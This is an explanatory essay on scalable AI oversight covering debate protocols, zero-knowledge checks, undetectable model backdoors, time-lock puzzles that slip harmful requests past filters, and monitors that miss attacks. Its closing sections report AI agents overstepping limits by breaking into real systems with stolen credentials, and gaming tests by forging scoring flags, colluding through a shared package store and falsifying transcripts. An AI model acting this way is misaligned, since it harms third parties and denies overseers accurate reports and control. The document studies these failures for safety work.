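An overseer has to judge an AI system's work as it arrives, and much of that work is too long or difficult to redo. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Suppose a model drafts 1,000-clause contracts. Its developer wants to train it on a lawyer's verdicts, but can't afford to have a lawyer read thousands of contracts in full. Skimming them isn't safe either. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

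Interactive proofs look like a solution because they let a weak verifier check a much stronger prover. For oversight, the prover would be a powerful AI model, Alice, and the verifier would be a person, Bob. With the sumcheck protocol, Bob can check a sum of a billion terms by reading 30 short formulas from Alice. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that a verifier with modest computing power can check any computation that fits in a moderate amount of memory, even one that would take exponentially long to run.

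### Human judgement as an oracle

At the end of the sumcheck protocol, Bob needs the value of a polynomial at a random point. Engineers can get this polynomial by turning a program into equations, but nobody can do that with a lawyer's opinion of a clause. Researchers therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can query but not reproduce. Laboratory tests and web searches can be oracles too. Shamir's theorem fails for computations that query an arbitrary oracle.

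Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no other protocol can fill the gap completely. For some t-step computations that query an oracle with random answers, the verifier must make a number of queries proportional to t, about as many as running the computation takes. This is true even if Alice and Bob can exchange many messages and cheats have limited computing power.

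The contract shows why, since it is acceptable only if every clause is. Suppose Alice lies about one of its 1,000 clauses and the rest are fine. If Bob asks a lawyer about 100 clauses chosen at random, he has a 10% chance of finding the bad one, and he can't learn anything about it from the lawyer's opinions of the other clauses.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had already proposed a way around this obstacle in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They added a second AI model, here called Carol, which argues against Alice while Bob judges.

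Suppose Carol disputes Alice's result for a long computation. They repeatedly halve the disputed part until one step remains, as a referee does when two operators of the same model disagree. In each round, Alice states the result at the midpoint, and Carol says which half contains the mistake. Bob checks only the remaining step, which takes at most one human judgement, so the method works with any oracle.

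Irving and his co-authors proved that debate can settle every problem covered by Shamir's theorem. A computation of 2<sup>100</sup> steps would take only 100 rounds of debate. But to state the halfway result, Alice would first have to perform 2<sup>99</sup> steps, so their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The method also assumes that one debater will argue for the truth. If Alice and Carol make the same mistake, or collude, Bob has no dispute to judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find this assumption particularly concerning because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. The theorem shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that a model will learn it in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should centre on learning.

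### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated under such rules, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, though this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can quickly run a similar test on a 600-digit number. But if the number is the product of two random 300-digit primes, no publicly known method can find those primes in a reasonable time.

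Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Carol has run the test, so she knows Alice is lying, but she has to say which range contains a factor. If she guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten more, and Carol has to guess again. To win, she would have to guess correctly hundreds of times in a row. Alice can do this without knowing the factors herself. Blum's coin toss is secure because factoring is hard, but here the same difficulty keeps Carol from exposing Alice's lie.

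### Later versions of debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person could check. Carol points to a step she thinks is wrong, and Bob judges only that step. Alice can no longer use ranges of numbers to hide an error, because she would have to list every possible factor. The method is called doubly-efficient debate because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs unlimited computing power.

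People's judgements differ, so Alice states probabilities. In one example, she reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude any with clear flaws in their methods. She estimates a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in one study. If Carol objects, human raters examine the study for flaws, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find one.

The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the review, provided that small changes in the raters' opinions can't change the conclusion much. It can still be very large. If shifting every probability by one percentage point would shift the probability of the final answer by at most one point, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version would have to use far fewer and accept a weaker guarantee.

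Alice's written argument may also be impractically long. For a large piece of software, she would have to explain how and why every part works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice breaks up her argument as the debate proceeds. Carol estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, which is easier than finding the error. Alice then picks one of the estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until they reach one simple enough for Bob to judge. If Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is, Carol gives each a probability of 90%. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Carol's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low, and Alice gets very little reward for pointing that out.

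The protocol reliably accepts an argument only if it is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An honest Alice can lose if her only arguments are correct but unstable, whereas a dishonest Alice loses on average even if hers are unstable. In July 2026, a revised version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

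Carol may also need much more computing power than Alice. If Alice makes q claims at a time, the proven limit on Carol's work contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Carol's estimates with random checks. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some method, and says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Carol checks one of the 66 at random, her chance of finding a false one is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the method, one error could overturn her conclusion. Carol could then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice would lose.

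Bob may not be able to judge a paper directly, so Alice may have to support her claim about it with further claims. With three levels like this, Carol reaches a false claim at the bottom in at least 1 debate in 64. About 190 debates are enough to expose the lie with 95% probability, whereas checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. This guarantee holds for each question, while prover–estimator debate gives only an average guarantee over many questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

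Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive findings come from tests in which the judge couldn't see the reference material, and that a lying model can win by being more convincing.

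### Checking one model without an opponent

Chen and colleagues do without Carol in two cases. In the first, a fairly simple formula called a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers, and Bob needs to query the oracle only once. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody has such a formula for a lawyer's opinions. In the second, the oracle can be anything, but the computation's result has to stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Alice must first commit to a list of the human judgements that she says the computation would receive, and prove that they lead to her result. Bob then chooses a few of the same questions at random and asks a real person.

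Spot-checking works well when the claimed score is far above the pass mark. Suppose a model must get at least 60% of 1,000 essay questions right to pass, and Alice claims that it got 75%. If the model failed, more than 15% of the grades she listed are wrong, and an examiner who regrades 19 essays chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding a wrong grade.

It doesn't suit the contract, where one bad clause matters. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more tolerant of errors by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But if nine people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, five wrong answers about one clause can change the result. Bob would have to check about 4,000 of the 9,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one of the five, which is more work than asking one lawyer about every clause.

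An overseer often controls the computer that runs the model, and Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this control in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. After each question, Bob, the overseer, restores the model to a saved state. The model has no memory of his other questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them, and Bob doesn't need a cryptographic commitment.

The researchers tested this with a simple image classifier as the oracle. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries, while running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million. The verifier saved computing time only on computations with more than about seven million queries. With people as the oracle, though, the number of queries would matter far more. The guarantee fails if the model can save notes somewhere that Bob doesn't reset. A regulator who doesn't control the developer's computers would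 have to rely on someone else to do the resetting.

### Why a private check can reveal the secret

Sometimes the overseer isn't supposed to see the data behind the work. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a company that has used AI to design a drug and wants to convince a partner that the molecule passes certain tests without revealing its structure. To run the tests itself, the partner would need a sample, and it could work out the structure from that. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no zero-knowledge protocol works for every such problem, even if the verifier can take much longer than the original computation took.

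The proof uses a table of random bits with m columns and 2<sup>m</sup> rows. Each row stands for a molecule and each column for a test, and a 0 means the molecule passes that test. Alice claims that some row is all zeros, and her secret is the label of that row. Anyone can look up a bit, but only by naming its row. Here is a table with m = 3.

| Row | Real table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
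| 001 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 1 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

The real table has no all-zero row, which is quite common. Each row is all zeros with probability 1/2<sup>m</sup>, so the chance that none is

(1 − 1/2<sup>m</sup>)<sup>2<sup>m</sup></sup>.

For m = 3 this is (7/8)<sup>8</sup>, or 34%. As m grows, it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%. The chance of exactly one all-zero row also approaches 1/e.

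Now suppose some protocol lets an honest Alice convince Bob without revealing her row. A dishonest Alice could try to use it with the real table above:

1. She picks a row at random, say 101, and runs the honest program as if that were her secret.
2. Whenever the program looks up a bit in row 101, she gives it a 0 instead of the real bit.
3. Bob follows the protocol and looks up bits in the real table.

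If Bob never looks at row 101, he sees exactly what he would see if an honest Alice were proving her claim about the altered table. He has to accept that claim, because it is true, and reject the false claim about the real table. He can only tell the two cases apart by looking at row 101.

Bob therefore also has to read the secret row when Alice is honest, which requires knowing its label. With m = 100, he has almost no chance of finding the label by himself, so he must learn it from Alice's messages. If the protocol's rates of wrong rejection and wrong acceptance are each at most 1%, Bob reads the secret row in at least 94% of the cases where there is exactly one.

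The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle, but real test results aren't random, so a private check might still be possible for a particular drug.

Debate doesn't solve the problem. If Alice and Carol both know the secret, a dishonest debater can tell Bob. If only Alice knows it, Carol and Bob count as a single verifier in the proof, and together they have to learn the secret row. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even honest debaters who keep to their task can disclose unwanted information in what they write.

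### Signed answers

Bob had to look up the secret row because he had no other way to check that Alice's bits were genuine. The solution, as with an expert's signed grades, is for the oracle to sign each answer together with the question. In the drug example, it works like this:

1. Alice sends the molecule to a laboratory, which signs the result of each test.
2. She proves in zero knowledge that she has a molecule with signed results for every test, that the signatures are valid, and that all the results are passes.
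3. Bob checks the proof with the laboratory's public key. He doesn't see the molecule or send the laboratory any questions.

Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so an ordinary zero-knowledge proof can show that it was done correctly. The proof is short and quick to check. The method works for every oracle if a secure hash function exists, and it needs neither an honest opponent nor a computation that tolerates errors.

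However, signed answers don't save the expert any work. In a debate, Alice predicts what people would say, and a person judges only the disputed point. With signed answers, somebody has to answer every question used in the computation. A lawyer would still have to judge all 1,000 clauses, so training on thousands of contracts would remain unaffordable. Signed answers make more sense when many people want to rely on the same check, because none of them has to repeat the lawyer's work.

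### Does this remove a trusted party?

Signed answers still require a trusted party, but they make clear who it is. Chiesa and colleagues acknowledge that the signer sees the questions, and that everyone trusts it to sign only genuine answers and keep its key secret.

In the other example, an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights. An AI system drafts an assessment from the employee's medical records, and a doctor answers the medical questions needed to check it and signs the answers. The employer can then verify the conclusion without seeing the records or trusting the AI system. But the employee must still trust the doctor to keep the records private, and the employer must trust the doctor to be honest and competent.

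This is still an improvement for the employer, who would have needed a doctor's opinion anyway. The doctor now only answers specific questions, and a signed answer is evidence if someone later disputes it. The employer could also require two doctors to agree, although both would then see the records.

The theorem assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but a laboratory may not. If the rules accept any signed result, Alice could repeat a borderline test until it passes and leave out the failures. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to sign only one result per molecule for each type of test.

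When the oracle is a database or an AI model, a chip can sign its answers, but everyone then relies on the chip maker. If a model's judgement replaces a person's, everyone also relies on whoever decided the model was good enough.

Debate also relies on trusted parties. Its theorems assume that the human judge answers correctly, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible. In their design, people judge disputes only during training. Once the model is in use, its answers stand unless the opposing model objects, so users depend on the opponent to detect mistakes. If one company trained both models on the same data, they may miss the same mistakes.

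## Why a verified computation is not a verified safe AI

Debates and signed answers help an overseer check one piece of work at a time. Anyone deciding whether to release an AI model needs a much broader assurance. Compare these two claims:

- This committed model gave this output on this input.
- This model will not cause serious harm when deployed.

FlashProve can prove that an AI model's computation was carried out correctly for short texts. Nobody can prove that the model is safe, and faster proof systems wouldn't help, because "safe" doesn't yet have a specification, a precise statement of the property that a proof or test should establish.

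| | One output | Safe deployment |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be true | The output matches the model's calculation | The model causes no serious harm, under some agreed definition of harm |
| Inputs | One | Everything that users, attackers and other software may send |
| Surroundings | Irrelevant | The people, tools and computers that the output can affect |
| Abilities | What the model did once | What it can do when it tries, with tools and many attempts |

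Harm is hard to define because simple rules forbid too much or too little. A ban on any output that contributes to an injury would stop a model from giving driving directions. A ban on weapons instructions alone would allow other harms. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. If people decide case by case, their judgement becomes an oracle, which limits oversight.

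Whether an output is harmful depends on where it is used. A command to delete every record in a database is harmless if the database is only for practice, but does real damage if it belongs to a customer.

A model's abilities also depend on how people use it. Ansari points out that extra computing power and software tools can make a model more capable after training. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times will probably see no successes, but a user who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one.

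### Proofs for 123 software libraries

AI has made it much easier to prove that software has a given property, provided engineers can write that property down. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company specialising in formal proofs about software, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

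Nobody has to read the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), because a small program called a proof checker verifies them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs about 239 entry points, small programs that engineers normally use to test a library with random data. The proofs show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no tester could try them all. A proof can cover them with general reasoning, for example by showing that a counter always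 stops before the end of a list, however long the list is.

The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it doesn't cover a fault in a real chip. It also doesn't show that the libraries work correctly. An image library that turned every file into a blank picture would never crash and would meet this specification.

Engineers call such mistakes logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs break implicit rules about how software should behave, and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The rule "don't crash" applies to every program, but somebody has to write out the other rules for each one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications and choosing assumptions become the bottleneck.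 They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the blank picture shows why they are right.

### Rice's theorem and impossible searches

Some writers argue that mathematics rules out any proof of AI safety. *The Verification Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that universal verification is impossible, citing Rice's theorem among other results.

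By Rice's theorem, from 1953, no checker can correctly tell for every program whether it ever prints the word "launch". The same holds for any other property of what programs do, unless all programs have it or none do. To see why, take any program, hide its normal output, and add a final line that prints "launch". The new program prints the word only if the original one finishes. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

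The essay is right that no universal checker exists, but a developer needs only a proof about one system, and the 123 libraries show that such proofs are possible. A checker may also return "don't know", and a regulator could refuse to approve any system that gets this result.

The theorem does not apply to a neural network of fixed size. Such a network always finishes calculating its next token, and it can receive only a limited number of different inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>5,120</sup> possible texts of 1,024 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10<sup>80</sup>).

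It is sometimes possible to prove that a neural network has a property without trying every input. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 artificial neurons. They also proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even a fast method would need a formal specification, and it is far easier to write one for "never advise a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left" than for "never cause serious harm".

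### Backdoors that tests can't find

A dishonest developer can make the search harder on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last few digits of the amount.

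In one version, the model checks whether those small details form a valid digital signature on the rest of the application, and approves the loan if they do. Only the company has the signing key, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. The method works on any classifier, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it undetectable only for the case where the bank can't look inside the model.

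Another version of the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training method exactly and cheats only when it chooses the random numbers that the method needs. Telling these numbers from honestly chosen ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. However, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, so it doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, or that anyone has done so.

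Such a model would pass a proof of training unless the proof also covered how the random numbers were generated. The bank could supply the numbers itself, or several servers could generate them with a coin-tossing protocol like Blum's. Either approach helps if the bank already knows which training method it wants. If the bank relies on the company's expertise to choose the method, the company has other ways to cheat.

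An attacker who can only tamper with training examples has a harder time planting a hidden backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through its training labels. Suppose an attacker needs 5,000 labelled examples to teach a model to recognise a secret trigger. An investigator with 5,000 similar examples can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

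Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But the investigator first has to get examples of the trigger, perhaps from records of an attack. The theorem also doesn't apply to a developer that edits the weights or picks the random numbers, so it is more reassuring about outsiders than about the company that trains the model.

### Filters outside the model

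Instead of proving that a model is safe, a developer could put a filter in front of it to block harmful requests. Ball and colleagues show how a user can get a harmful request past a filter by hiding it in a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve.

One kind of puzzle uses repeated squaring. Suppose we start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 21 each time. The results alternate between 4 and 16, ending at 16. If we replace 21 with the product of two huge secret primes, the only known way to get the answer is to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

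Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2<sup>1,024</sup>. Since 21 = 3 × 7, the remainders of the powers of 2 when divided by 21 repeat every (3 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 12 steps. Dividing 1,024 by 12 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16.

An attacker can use the shortcut to find the puzzle's answer, encrypt a harmful request with it, and encode the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

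Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles are secure, there are models that no such filter can protect. Even a slower filter fails if the attacker and the model share a secret key. The researchers prove a similar result for filters that check answers. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's ordinary ones.

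These theorems show that no filter can guarantee safety for every model someone might build. This is narrower than Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorems don't show that existing models look for hidden puzzles and obey them. Someone would have to build a model that does, and the researchers accept that their example may be contrived. The result about answers also uses a definition of harm constructed for the purpose. A filter may still stop most harmful requests to an ordinary model.

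### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to write the missing specification. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. They doubt that testing alone can provide such guarantees. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its owner can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than three times per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Conditions may change, for example, if other drivers become more aggressive once they get used to such cars.

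"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose an AI system controls the outlet of a reservoir with a 10-metre wall and reads the water level once an hour.

- **World model:** Rain and rivers raise the level by at most 1 metre an hour, and opening the outlet lowers it by 2 metres an hour.
- **Safety specification:** The water never rises above 10 metres.
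- **Verifier:** A program proves that the AI system always keeps the water below that level, if the world model is right.

If the AI system's only input is the water level in whole centimetres, the verifier can run it on all 1,001 readings from 0 to 10 metres. Suppose the verifier finds that the system always opens the outlet above 8 metres. The outlet is then closed only after a reading of 8 metres or lower, and the water can reach at most 9 metres before the next reading. When the outlet is open, the level falls by at least a metre an hour. The water therefore never rises above 9 metres, provided it starts below that.

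If a storm raises the water level by 3 metres in an hour, the reservoir can overflow even though the proof is still valid for the modelled world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models to exaggerate danger where possible, for instance by assuming heavier rain than anyone has recorded.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson is also very sceptical that such methods will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the physical world.

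*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers both critics. Under the proposal, a verifier can calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that improves with more computing, instead of formally proving everything. Some supporters add that only proof can protect infrastructure from powerful AI attackers, because they will look for the one case that testers missed.

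The library proofs strengthen the supporters' case, because producing proofs now looks like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2024, but they don't resolve Hatfield-Dodds's objection. Engineers have good models of reservoirs, but nobody has a mathematical model of how millions of people will react to an AI system's advice. For now, the proposal is much more promising for a narrow system with a few inputs than for a general assistant.

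### Claude models in real systems

In the first seven months of 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during four sets of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the test machines connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

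Protocols could have settled some of the questions that followed.

| Question | Could a protocol have answered it? |
|---|---|
| Which model ran, and what had Anthropic told it? | Yes, with commitments to the weights and instructions and a proof of each output |
| Did the test machines reach the internet? | Yes, with independent taps on every network connection |
| Has anyone altered the transcript since? | Yes, with a hash in a public log |
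| Did the model believe it was in a simulation? | No |
| Was its behaviour reckless? | No, because people have to decide what counts as reckless |

A proof that the model had received its instructions would have been valid even though the instructions were false. Taps would have been more useful because they could have exposed the open connection as soon as a model used it.

Anthropic changed its mind about what the models had believed. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

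A later assessment by Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, adding clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. A hash could show that both reports used the same transcript, but not which report had interpreted it correctly.

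Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning also misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated. A proof that the monitor had run correctly wouldn't have revealed this mistake.

### OpenAI agents and the scoring system

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

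The agents communicated by creating folders in a shared store of software packages, which they had permission to use. Even if OpenAI had proved that its network blocked all direct connections between agents, the agents could still have sent every one of these messages. The proof's world model would have left out the shared store.

The test's specification had a gap. The designers wanted evidence that each agent had broken into a piece of software, but the scoring program checked only for a secret string, called a flag, that the agent was supposed to retrieve by breaking in. The test generated the flags with a keyed hash. Within hours the agents had worked out how, so they could produce a correct flag without breaking into anything. METR believes the scoring program would have accepted it. An agent could also have given a valid zero-knowledge proof that it knew the flag, without having broken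 in.

The agents wrongly thought the scorer would also read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated were partly false, usually because an agent had run a different command from the one it appeared to run. Committing to a transcript afterwards would only have preserved the false version. A proof of inference would expose any changes the agent had made to the model's words in the record. But if the agent had changed what the computer did on receiving those words, the proof would still be valid, and investigators would need a separate record of the commands the computer ran.

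METR also found that agents had looked for ways to tamper with the grading process. OpenAI has described a later compromise of its own infrastructure, but METR's investigation didn't cover it.

A protocol could catch an agent that changed a test's settings. The company would commit to the settings before the test and run the scorer on a chip that includes them in its attestation. It could require an employee's signature for any authorised change. But if an agent gained access to the employee's signing system, it could sign its own changes, and those signatures would be valid, like the ones on the stolen Binance payments.

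### Evidence for investigators

METR wants independent investigators to have deep access after incidents like these. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would need to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data.

Protocols can support most of these. With commitments and a log of every run, investigators could check whether they had the right model and all the transcripts. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but overlooked a group of transcripts from machines with internet access, and the fourth incident was in that group. Outsiders could have compared the review with such a log, though they would still have had to work out which runs mattered.

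Protocols can also let a developer publish evidence without exposing victims. Anthropic released the transcript of the PyPI attack so that others could examine its analysis. A developer could commit to such a transcript as a Merkle tree with one entry for each action, then publish the root and withhold only the entries that would endanger someone. Readers could check each published entry against the root and see how many were missing. They could then debate whether the model had been reckless without first disputing what it did.
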